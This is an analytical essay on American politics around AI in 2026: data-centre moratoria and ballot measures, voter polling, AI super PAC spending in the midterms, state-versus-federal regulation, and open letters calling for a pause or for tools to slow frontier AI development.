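In May 2026 Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, ruled out a "flat-out moratorium". Two months later she imposed one and then made it a centrepiece of her re-election campaign, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Her order of 14 July made New York the first state to halt permits for large data centres.

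The order only pauses certain state environmental permits for centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. Hochul describes it as lasting a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) says it has no fixed deadline and runs until officials finish a study of the industry's effects. In June the state legislature had passed a stricter bill, which would pause permits for centres of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). A trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI prefers Hochul's order. By 23 November she had neither signed nor vetoed the legislature's bill, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

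Other states moved in the same direction but did not go as far. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium earlier in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reports that Arizona paused new sales-tax breaks for data centres for three years. The most surprising change was in Texas. In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott had called the state the "epicenter" of AI development, but before the 2026 election he froze new projects while regulators studied their use of water and power.

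Local governments had gone much further. By August, more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centres, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). It also reports a Heatmap poll of 2,045 registered voters in which three-quarters opposed having one nearby, a swing of 33 points in a year. Politicians were mostly following their voters. Hochul changed her position in two months, which is very fast for a state government, because an election was coming and public opinion was already settled.

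### The November ballot measures

In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five local measures on data centres in four states. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 such measures and favoured new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Several news outlets reported that 40 of the 41 measures passed, which is slightly wrong because opponents won one of those 40 votes by defeating a measure. That vote was apparently in Boulder City, Nevada, where voters refused to allow data centres on public land. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects, but did not vote to approve any construction.

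The totals also vary by source. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures, five of which had no results by the next morning. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites Ballotpedia's figures for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 decided measures went against data centres. These counts come from journalists, lawyers and trackers, and Ohio's election boards had until 24 November to certify theirs. Certification is unlikely to have reversed many results, because the margins were wide. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard voted for bans by 76% and 77%, and Alhambra, California, did so by 82%.

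Many of the measures on data centres set limits rather than bans, so headlines about a national vote to ban data centres were exaggerated. The most common kind, especially in the Midwest, capped a centre's electricity demand, usually at 25 megawatts. Others required voters' approval for large projects or imposed a 180-day pause. In Ohio, which had about half the measures, Truthout (2026) counted outright bans in 11 municipalities and other restrictions in seven.

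The 41 places were not a fair sample of American towns either. Citizens started more than half of the measures and had to gather signatures and survive legal challenges, so those votes took place where opponents were already well organised. Campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, collected only about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a data centre's tax incentives. A proposal to ban large centres across Ohio needed 413,487 signatures by July and did not qualify for the ballot. The polls are therefore a better guide to what Americans in general think, though the measures better reflect how many have organised.

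### AI or an industrial neighbour?

In August 2026, researchers connected with the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults for their views on data centres and for their reasons in their own words. According to the researchers' account in Talking Points Memo (2026), 65% opposed having a data centre in their community and 11% would support one. Opposition was 76% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 52% among Republicans.

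| Reason people gave | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

If the researchers counted each person only once, 53% cited the environment, quality of life or utility costs, four times the share who expressed distrust of AI. A smelter that used as much water and electricity would provoke the same complaints, so the typical opponent's case fails the deletion test for conflict over AI.

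Other polls have had similar results. The Washington Times (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which half of the people opposed to a local data centre mentioned its effect on resources. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes polling in which people's support depended most on whether they thought a centre would make their community a better place to live, which mattered more than even the electricity bill.

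Politicians' remedies also suggest that they see data centres as a local nuisance. Hochul proposed that developers pay communities $1 million per megawatt, which would be $1 billion for a project the size of East Fishkill's. Donald Trump suggested a "dividend" and claimed that unpopular data centres become popular once there is a financial deal, though he gave no examples. If money or quieter fans would satisfy the opponents, they are not trying to stop AI, because neither would address a fear that AGI could kill everyone.

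One reason to call this a conflict over AI is that opinion changed quickly. Americans have lived near data centres for decades, and few objected until companies began building enormous ones for AI. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) found that support had fallen sharply since January, particularly among Democrats. Gallup found that about seven in ten people opposed a data centre nearby, while only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant, which suggests that people object to more than ordinary industrial nuisance. But larger buildings and rising bills could explain much of this without any new hostility to AI.

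The 25-megawatt caps roughly separate conventional data centres from the giant ones companies want for AI, so a town can keep the buildings that store its hospital's records and refuse the ones that train chatbots. The noisy centre in Brazoria used 17 megawatts and would be legal under most of these caps. A town worried only about noise would have limited noise directly. Still, a giant centre uses much more power, and one of the strictest Kansas measures is plainly about water. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that the measure is a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons a day, whatever their computers do.

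Survey wording probably also affects how many opponents cite AI. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* listed five possible influences on people's opinions, including AI development, and close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said they had considered all five. Similarly, in surveys about unemployment, many people blamed technology when it was on a list, but hardly anyone mentioned it unprompted. AI seems to be a consideration for most opponents but the main concern of few. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the poll asked about the two together, so it can't show how much each mattered.

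Most local disputes are therefore mainly about living near an industrial site. But 13% of American adults is still tens of millions of people, and some of the activists among them object to AI because it may replace workers or weaken people's ability to think. They attend the same meetings and sign the same petitions as neighbours who only want quiet. Supporters of data centres also keep bringing AI into the argument. Trump's administration defends the centres as essential to beating China on AI, which invites opponents to argue about that race as well.

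### Earlier disputes abroad

People in other countries fought data centres before generative AI became popular. In Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 23,000 people, Meta planned to build one on 166 hectares of farmland. The council approved the plan in December 2021. Three months later, a local party that opposed it came first in the council elections. Meta suspended the project and then abandoned it. Meanwhile, the Dutch government had paused new permits for the largest centres for nine months.

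In 2019, residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, began organising against a Google data centre that would have drawn up to 169 litres of water a second during a long drought. In 2024 an environmental court partly revoked its permit, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. The new design could address much of the complaint because the residents had objected to the water use, not to what the computers were for.

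Ireland restricted data centres more because of engineers' concerns about the electricity supply than because of protests. Data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 21% in 2023. From 2021 the grid operator in effect stopped connecting new ones around Dublin because it feared shortages. In December 2025 the regulator allowed connections again but required new centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their demand, much as Bowring wants in the United States.

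These cases strengthen the view that data centres cause conflict because they are large and use a lot of water. The Zeewolde election took place eight months before the release of ChatGPT, so it preceded AGI by any definition, but it is weak evidence of conflict over AI. Public First calls strong opposition a "uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". This is compatible with the foreign disputes, since a town can fiercely oppose a project while most of the country has no opinion about it. In the United States, hundreds of towns began opposing data centres at about the same time, and national politicians took sides.

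### How much capacity opponents have stopped

Opponents have won many votes but stopped few projects. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that the 300 or more local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. The figure is secondhand and probably too low, since it can't include projects that companies quietly decided not to propose, but it gives a sense of scale.

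| United States capacity | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Data centres already operating | About 49 |
| Planned or under construction | Nearly 350 |
| Expected to open by 2027 | 38 |
| Waiting for grid connections in New York, May 2026 | Nearly 12 |
| Delayed by local bans | 2.3 |

The delayed projects amount to about 6% of the capacity expected by 2027, or less than 1% of everything planned. If New York never approved any of the nearly 12 gigawatts that DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports in the state's queue, opponents would have stopped about 4% of planned capacity. Even this estimate may be too high, because developers often apply in several places when they intend to build only one centre. Texas could change the estimate considerably, since it has some of the country's largest AI projects and its freeze could outlast the election.

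A ban can also pass after the developer has withdrawn. Monterey Park, California, voted for one in June, but Governing reports that the developer had withdrawn in March. The vote therefore did not stop any planned project, though the earlier protests may have driven the developer away, and the ban prevents a future council from inviting another.

Most of the November measures will affect future projects more than current ones. State laws often protect developers who already have permits. National Law Review expects approved sites to become more valuable as new ones become harder to get, and their owners may be able to charge higher rents. Opponents could therefore make the largest companies' existing data centres more profitable.

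Companies can also adapt by using smaller sites. OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the usual cap. It would take forty 25-megawatt sites to replace a one-gigawatt campus. Spreading computers across these sites would make it harder to train a single large model, which works best with computers close together, but would be much less of a problem for answering users' questions. Companies can build abroad too, although Trump threatened after the election to penalise those that do.

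So far this is not enough to slow AI much. On the earlier estimate of how computing power affects progress, a one-off loss of 6% of its computing power would set a developer back by less than three weeks. The shortage of power plants is a larger obstacle. According to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *PJM capacity auction signals higher electricity costs in 2026* (2025), PJM's December 2025 auction fell 6.6 gigawatts short of what the grid needed for reliability. That is nearly three times the capacity that local bans had delayed. The shortage also raises electricity bills, so opposition is likely to keep growing where companies already have the most trouble finding power.

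## AI in the United States elections of 2026

On 3 November 2026, the day of the ballot measures on data centres, Americans also elected a new Congress and 36 governors. A ballot measure covers a single issue, while voters choose a candidate on many issues at once, so someone can vote to keep a data centre out of town and still re-elect the politician who gave it a tax break. Races for office are therefore a harder test of whether people's opinions about AI affect how they vote.

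Democrats won both the House and the Senate, and several of their winning candidates had campaigned against data centres and the technology industry. Two rival networks of political committees also spent tens of millions of dollars because they disagreed about how to regulate AI. Electoral conflict over AI requires opposing positions on it that shift votes, money or nominations. Money clearly shifted in 2026, but it is much harder to tell whether votes did.

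### Two ways of asking what matters

In an NBC News poll in October, 3% of voters said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. In NBC's exit poll a few weeks later, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that commentators used the first figure to argue that data centres hardly mattered, and it uses the second to argue that they did. Both figures can be right, because voters can consider an issue a major factor in their vote without considering it the most important one facing the country.

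When a pollster asks for the single most important issue, each person can give only one answer, so one issue can gain share only if another loses it. People who are asked to rate each issue on a list can call all of them crucial. Suppose that 97 out of 100 voters care most about prices and almost as much about AI, while the other three care most about AI. Only 3% would name AI as the most important issue, but up to 100% could rate it as crucial.

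The first question misses any issue that people rank second, and it can miss an issue that affects them through another one. *Reason* points out that voters worry about data centres mainly because of electricity prices, and that the cost of living was the most common answer in the October poll. The second question exaggerates concern, because respondents can call an issue important without choosing it over others, and the pollster has already brought it up. Ratings are most useful for comparing items on the same list.

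Voters rate AI well below corruption and the cost of living in importance. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% of voters called AI a crucial issue and 33% called it major, a total of 56%. On the same scale, 90% rated corruption as crucial or major, and 89% rated the cost of living that way.

| Question | AI | Other issues |
|---|---|---|
| Single most important issue, October | 3% | Cost of living came first |
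| Crucial or major factor in the vote, November | 56% | Corruption 90%, cost of living 89% |

When the AP Voter Poll also asked for a single top issue, about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump. Sondaj AP în ziua alegerilor*, a Romanian report. That left about three in ten for all other issues, including health care, immigration and AI.

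AI's importance to voters is growing quickly from a low base. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than twice the share in December, though AI remained far behind jobs and the cost of living.

CNN reported that 57% of voters in the exit polls expected AI mostly to hurt society. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives a figure of two-thirds, from NBC. Pollsters adjust early exit-poll figures to match the election results, as Edwards-Levy (2025) explains in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, but it isn't clear that this accounts for the difference. Even on CNN's lower figure, at least 34% of voters expected AI to do harm but did not call it crucial to their vote (57% minus the 23% who called it crucial).

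### When an issue changes a vote

An issue changes someone's vote only if they care about it, see a difference between the candidates on it, and would otherwise have voted the other way. Nearly everyone says corruption matters, for example, but both parties say they oppose it, so a voter who hates corruption still has to decide which party to believe.

The exit polls measured only how much voters cared. If half of the 23% who called AI and data centres crucial saw a difference between the candidates, and a tenth of those would otherwise have voted the other way, then about 1.2% of all voters switched (0.23 × 0.5 × 0.1). Both the half and the tenth are guesses. Since each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, the margin would move by about 2.3 points, enough to decide a close race.

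In an August survey on why Americans oppose data centres, opponents preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, according to the researchers' account in Talking Points Memo. Opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. This is some of the best evidence that the issue helped Democrats.

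But voters' opinions of Donald Trump could also have influenced their opinions of data centres. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which people's views of data centres changed when pollsters linked the projects to Trump. A voter who turned against Trump over prices might then have turned against the data centres he defends. Many opponents of data centres also did not base their vote on the issue. Most Republican voters opposed having a data centre nearby and still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

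### Ohio's Senate race

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, had represented Ohio in the Senate for 18 years before he lost his seat in 2024. In 2026 he ran against Jon Husted, the Republican whom the governor had appointed to Vice-President JD Vance's former Senate seat. Brown's advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". His billboards directed voters to a website that blamed Husted for the 226 data centres in the state, according to Truthout.

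Brown's supporters mainly attacked Husted for voting to give developers tax breaks. Husted had proposed a law in 2025 to require companion chatbots to check users' ages, so the race was not simply between a supporter and an opponent of AI regulation. But he could not distance himself from Trump's opposition to regulation, according to Nazzaro and Frazin.

In an internal memo, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and said they were hurting him more than anything else in the race. This is better evidence than what the winners said afterwards, because the committee had no reason to flatter Brown. Still, campaign staff may prefer to blame one issue rather than an unpopular president. Brown did best among younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was bad, according to CBS News (2026), and Democrats made large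 gains with these groups nationwide.

The national swing towards Democrats was so large that it is hard to credit data centres with the result. KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups* (2026) reports that Democratic House candidates won women by 19 points, 13 more than in 2024, and men by 2 points, a shift of 16. If half the voters were women, the overall swing was about 14.5 points. Subtracting that from Trump's winning margins in 2024 gives a rough estimate of the results to expect if AI had no special effect.

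| State | Trump's margin, 2024 | Expected after a 14.5-point swing | Winner, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio (Senate) | 11 points | Democrat ahead by about 3 | Democrat |
| Texas (governor) | 14 points | About even | Democrat |
| South Carolina (Senate) | 18 points | Republican ahead by 3 or 4 | Democrat |

Brown needed even less help than the table suggests. He lost by less than four points in 2024, when Trump carried the state by 11, so an average swing would have comfortably returned him to the Senate. Data centres may have added to his margin, or offset the $55 million that a committee funded by cryptocurrency companies spent against him.

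South Carolina is the only one of the three states where the national swing was not enough to explain the result. The Republican, Darline Graham, had the support of a pro-industry AI network, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". But Andrews also promised phone-free schools and better protection for children online. States never all swing by the same amount, and a gap of three or four points could easily have come from differences between the candidates.

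### The Texas governor's race

By the end of the Texas campaign, both candidates for governor wanted to limit data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican incumbent, had dropped his earlier enthusiasm for them and announced a pause in new permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some, and the state had to shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only" and promised her own moratorium.

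*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Hinojosa won, but so did nearly every other Democrat running statewide. A cause that affected the whole party, such as Trump's unpopularity, explains these results better than Abbott's record on data centres. Hispanic voters, a large part of the Texas electorate, also moved towards the Democrats by more than the national average. CBS News (2026) describes the national election as a referendum on Trump, in which most voters said that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was wrong.

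Advertising data gives another reason to doubt that opposing data centres won votes. Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not, according to figures cited by *Reason*. Just before the election, campaign staff in both parties had told the *New York Post* that the message was performing poorly. *Reason* argues that when every candidate has turned against data centres, nobody gains much by attacking them. Democrats may also have used the issue most where they expected to struggle. Both explanations are consistent with voters caring about data centres, but neither is evidence that the issue won votes.

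### Georgia in 2025

An election in Georgia in November 2025 had already suggested that politicians could lose office over data centres. Voters removed two Republicans from the Public Service Commission, which sets the rates that the state's largest electricity company may charge. The Democrats who replaced them each won roughly 60% of the vote, although their party had not won a statewide election for state-level office since 2006. Electricity bills had risen repeatedly, and the company was planning to add a lot of generating capacity for data centres.

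The commission mainly regulates utilities, so a vote for a commissioner is better evidence of voters' views on electricity than a vote for a senator. But people can be angry about their electricity bills without thinking about AI, and Democrats did well in most places that day. Fortune (2025) wrote that the results suggested data centres had mattered to voters, but noted that no exit poll had yet confirmed this.

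New Jersey elected a Democratic governor on the same day, but voters who called electricity a major problem preferred the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, according to the exit poll reported by CBS News (2025). This casts doubt on the claim in Fortune (2025) that December that electricity bills had helped Democrats win there.

### How much the AI committees spent

Leading the Future, the largest network of super PACs working on AI, wants light regulation. Its main donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic and has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic specified that its money could not be spent on elections. Other companies have their own committees, and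 Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta has funded some in Texas and California.

Published totals for this money range from about $50 million to $237 million. Most of them are defensible, but they count different things.

The networks announce much larger sums than they report in federal filings. In its filing for August to December 2025, Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $50,310,579. The group told NOTUS (2026) that it had raised $125 million in the second half of that year, including money raised by affiliated committees and nonprofits. The nonprofits don't have to name their donors, so outsiders can't check most of the other $75 million. Some of the announced money may also have been pledged but not yet received. The network later claimed to have $140 million committed, but Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million after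 OpenAI employees objected to the network's campaign in New York.

Transfers between committees can make the totals too high. Leading the Future gave $10 million each to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission. Adding up what all three committees paid out counts that $20 million twice. Tech Influence Watch, which the writer Molly White runs as part of Citation Needed, reports that the three together raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million campaigning for or against candidates.

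Researchers also disagree about which committees to include. Tech Oversight Project's *Election 2026* (2026) tracks 17 committees using tax records and federal election filings. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) gives White's August figures, which cover only federal races.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $50.3 million raised | Leading the Future's main committee, August to December 2025 |
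| $125 million raised | The whole network, second half of 2025, by its own account |
| $237 million raised, $54 million spent | 17 technology committees, by June 2026 |
| $107 million raised, $55.5 million spent | AI committees in federal races, by August 2026 |
| $79 million spent | 68 House and Senate seats, whole election |
| $117 million spent | Public First ($63 million, its own figure) and Leading the Future (at least $54 million) |

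The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile. The $79 million is White's final count, which Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future spent about $27 million of it in primaries and $10 million in the general election, which leaves about $42 million for all other AI committees combined. At least $21 million of Public First's claimed $63 million must fall outside White's count. That money may have gone to state races, general advertising about AI, or staff. Leading the Future's total also includes spending outside Congress, such as more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida.

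Federal filings don't always show who received a super PAC's money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Intercept, which found that the Leading the Future network had paid more than $30 million to new companies in Delaware. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained that this hid the real suppliers. The network says its methods are legal, and the Federal Election Commission did not have enough members to rule on the complaint.

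### Why the spending slowed

The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in primaries and then largely stopped, according to the Intercept's analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First had spent $1.1 million, together about a seventh of the networks' total spending.

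Political groups focused on AI spent $21.3 million of their primary money for and against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had helped write the RAISE Act, the state's law on the most powerful AI models. Leading the Future campaigned against him, and Public First campaigned for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated an opponent but did not gain a supporter. Bores told the Intercept that the spending had made AI a more prominent issue.

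This race is the clearest electoral conflict over AI so far. Two organised groups with opposed demands about AI fought over a nomination three months before Brockman's claim about Astra. The conflict therefore came before AGI, unless the models already on sale by then count as AGI.

Voters may not have realised that the groups were fighting about AI. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026) found that advertisements from AI committees usually avoided mentioning AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one that praised a Utah Republican by repeating Trump's endorsement and another that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. In 2026 the committees treated AI as a subject for lawmakers and donors. They would have had less reason to leave it out of their advertisements if it had been a reliable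 way to win votes.

Observers told Sledge that the networks pulled back because they had underestimated public anger about data centres and AI. A poll for Guardrails Alliance, a committee that opposes Leading the Future, found that about three-quarters of likely voters in three states would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance had an interest in that result, but Sam Altman also said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future gave a different reason. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, it thought its money was more effective in primaries because candidates are still becoming known and forming their views on AI. Fewer people also vote in primaries, so each advertisement can make more difference.

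The network spent heavily in only one competitive general election, where its committees supported Graham with $4.8 million. About half of that came from Building the Future, a new committee. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still showed no donations to Building the Future on 1 December, because the latest figures ran only to the end of September. Voters could not have learned from the committee's filings who was funding it.

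Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, and Public First's won 10 of 17. These results are weak evidence of which group was more persuasive, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. Both groups were also small compared with other donors. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, according to NDTV Profit.

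### Divided parties

AI divides each party internally more than it divides Republicans from Democrats. Among voters, the split is mostly among Republicans, about half of whom oppose a local data centre, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. Many Americans trust neither party to handle AI, according to Boudreau.

Republican politicians disagree openly about AI. Trump has defended data centres and opposed most regulation, while Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has criticised their unchecked growth. Byron Donalds accepted Leading the Future's help in his campaign for governor of Florida and then supported the kind of state rules its donors oppose.

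Democrats also disagree about how to treat the AI industry, though the November results may have settled some of this. Leading the Future's three largest beneficiaries early in the campaign were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* (2026). One of them, Ritchie Torres of New York, had introduced a bill that critics thought too friendly to the industry. Other Democrats want to confront AI companies. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressives in the House, called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

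Neither party has wanted to appear friendly to the AI industry. Hundreds of advertisements attacked data centres between late August and late October, and candidates on both sides accused their opponents of serving AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026 Midterms* (2026). As with corruption, the parties compete to look tougher on something that neither will defend.

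Democrats now control Congress and believe the issue of AI helped them, while Trump still supports the industry. If Democrats make regulation a party cause and Republicans defend the president, voters will find it easier to tell the parties apart on AI, and the issue could start to change more votes. Some Republicans would prefer to act before the Democrats do. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the party's promise to beat China had not resonated where it needed to.

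European evidence also suggests that support for regulation crosses ideological lines. The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in 2024 by 523 votes to 46, more than any single political camp could have supplied. In Battiston and colleagues' survey of Germany, Italy and the United States, 64% of respondents wanted politicians to intervene over AI and jobs. Left-wing parties win far less than 64% of the vote in Germany and Italy, so if support there was close to the overall figure, many centrist and right-wing voters must have agreed.

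But a socialist who wants to protect jobs and a conservative who wants subsidies for AI companies could both say they want the government to intervene. Ideology matters more for what kind of intervention people want than for whether they want it, at least among politicians. In Chueri and Törnberg's study of parliaments, the radical left mostly described AI as a threat to work, while other parties mostly described it as an opportunity. European parties could therefore agree on safety rules for AI and still fight over who should pay for its effects on employment.

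### Washington against the states

The two networks mainly disagree about who should regulate AI. Leading the Future wants Congress to override state laws with a single set of national rules, an approach called pre-emption. Companies argue that they can't follow fifty different sets of rules. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has passed very little AI regulation, so pre-emption could replace state rules with weaker ones or none.

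In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law himself. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws as part of a national framework, and Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, supported it.

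The election made it harder for Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on advanced AI, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's, will now sit in the House. Public First helped both of them. They can oppose a national law that would weaken their states' laws, but they are only two of 435 members.

Either side can block the other in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to get past determined opponents. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes. Pre-emption would need them too. If neither side can find 60 votes, the industry avoids strict national rules, but the states keep their laws and can pass more. That outcome is worse for Leading the Future than for Public First, because the companies can't get a single national rulebook unless Congress acts.

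## Conflict over whether to build general AI at all

Neither Leading the Future nor Public First campaigns for companies to stop building AI. De Garis predicted a deeper conflict, over whether anyone should build machines far more intelligent than people. Campaigners have organised around that question since 2023, mostly by collecting signatures. Everyone who signed the latest major letter works for a company that builds advanced AI.

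### What the letters ask for

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company that year. The major laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

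The letter asked whether we should develop minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which is nearly de Garis's question, but the six-month pause it proposed would only postpone the answer. In October 2025 the same institute published a statement that came much closer to what de Garis's Terrans want. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser.

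The statement would not stop a company from building AGI, which falls well short of superintelligence on all but the most demanding definitions. The ban could come after AGI, like the war de Garis expected, and still achieve its purpose.

The third letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all employed by companies that build the most advanced models. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The opening, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

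Their demand is milder than either of the earlier ones. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are*, reports that they want the United States government to help build the tools for slowing AI down in case that becomes necessary. People could sign whether they wanted a slowdown immediately or thought one would never be needed. That probably helped the letter attract so many senior people, and it makes the number of signatures a poor measure of support for a slowdown.

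Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

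Amodei's reason is similar to the worry that AGI will arrive before the public reacts. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in only four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If he is right about both speeds, a government that starts preparing only when a slowdown becomes necessary will be too late. This is the best argument for the July letter's request for tools that nobody has yet decided to use.

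Some letters assume that someone will build advanced AI. *We Must Act Now*, published two weeks before *Pacing the Frontier*, warned of an economic transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. More than 200 economists, researchers, executives and Nobel laureates signed it, according to CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026). The signatories asked governments and businesses to prepare for the transformation, so their letter is more relevant to the disputes over jobs than to de Garis's question.

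### Builders who want to slow down

The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* don't fit de Garis's division into Cosmists and Terrans. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and started a company to build superintelligence safely. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

It can make sense to build something as fast as possible while asking a government to slow everyone down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem after a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two companies each value the possible outcomes like this, with the first company's score first:

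| | Second company slows | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| **First company slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First company races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second company slows, the first scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the second races, the first scores 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better either way, so both race and score 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed. Neither company can bring about that outcome alone, but a government that could restrain both would leave them better off by their own standards.

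This works only if the government can tell whether each company has slowed down and can restrain all the important competitors. It also assumes that the companies' fears are sincere. Established companies sometimes ask for rules because the rules will cost smaller rivals more, and the July letter would be an easy way to look responsible. But many of the signatories are ordinary employees, who gain less than their employers do from burdening a rival, so the cynical explanation is less convincing for them than for the executives.

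The companies also disagree about whom to restrain. Shortly before *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign it. Willison reports that the company published its own position three days later, in which Amodei warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than America's. He wanted a crackdown on the industrial-scale copying of models, which is done by training new models on the originals' answers. But Anthropic said it had never advocated banning open weights.

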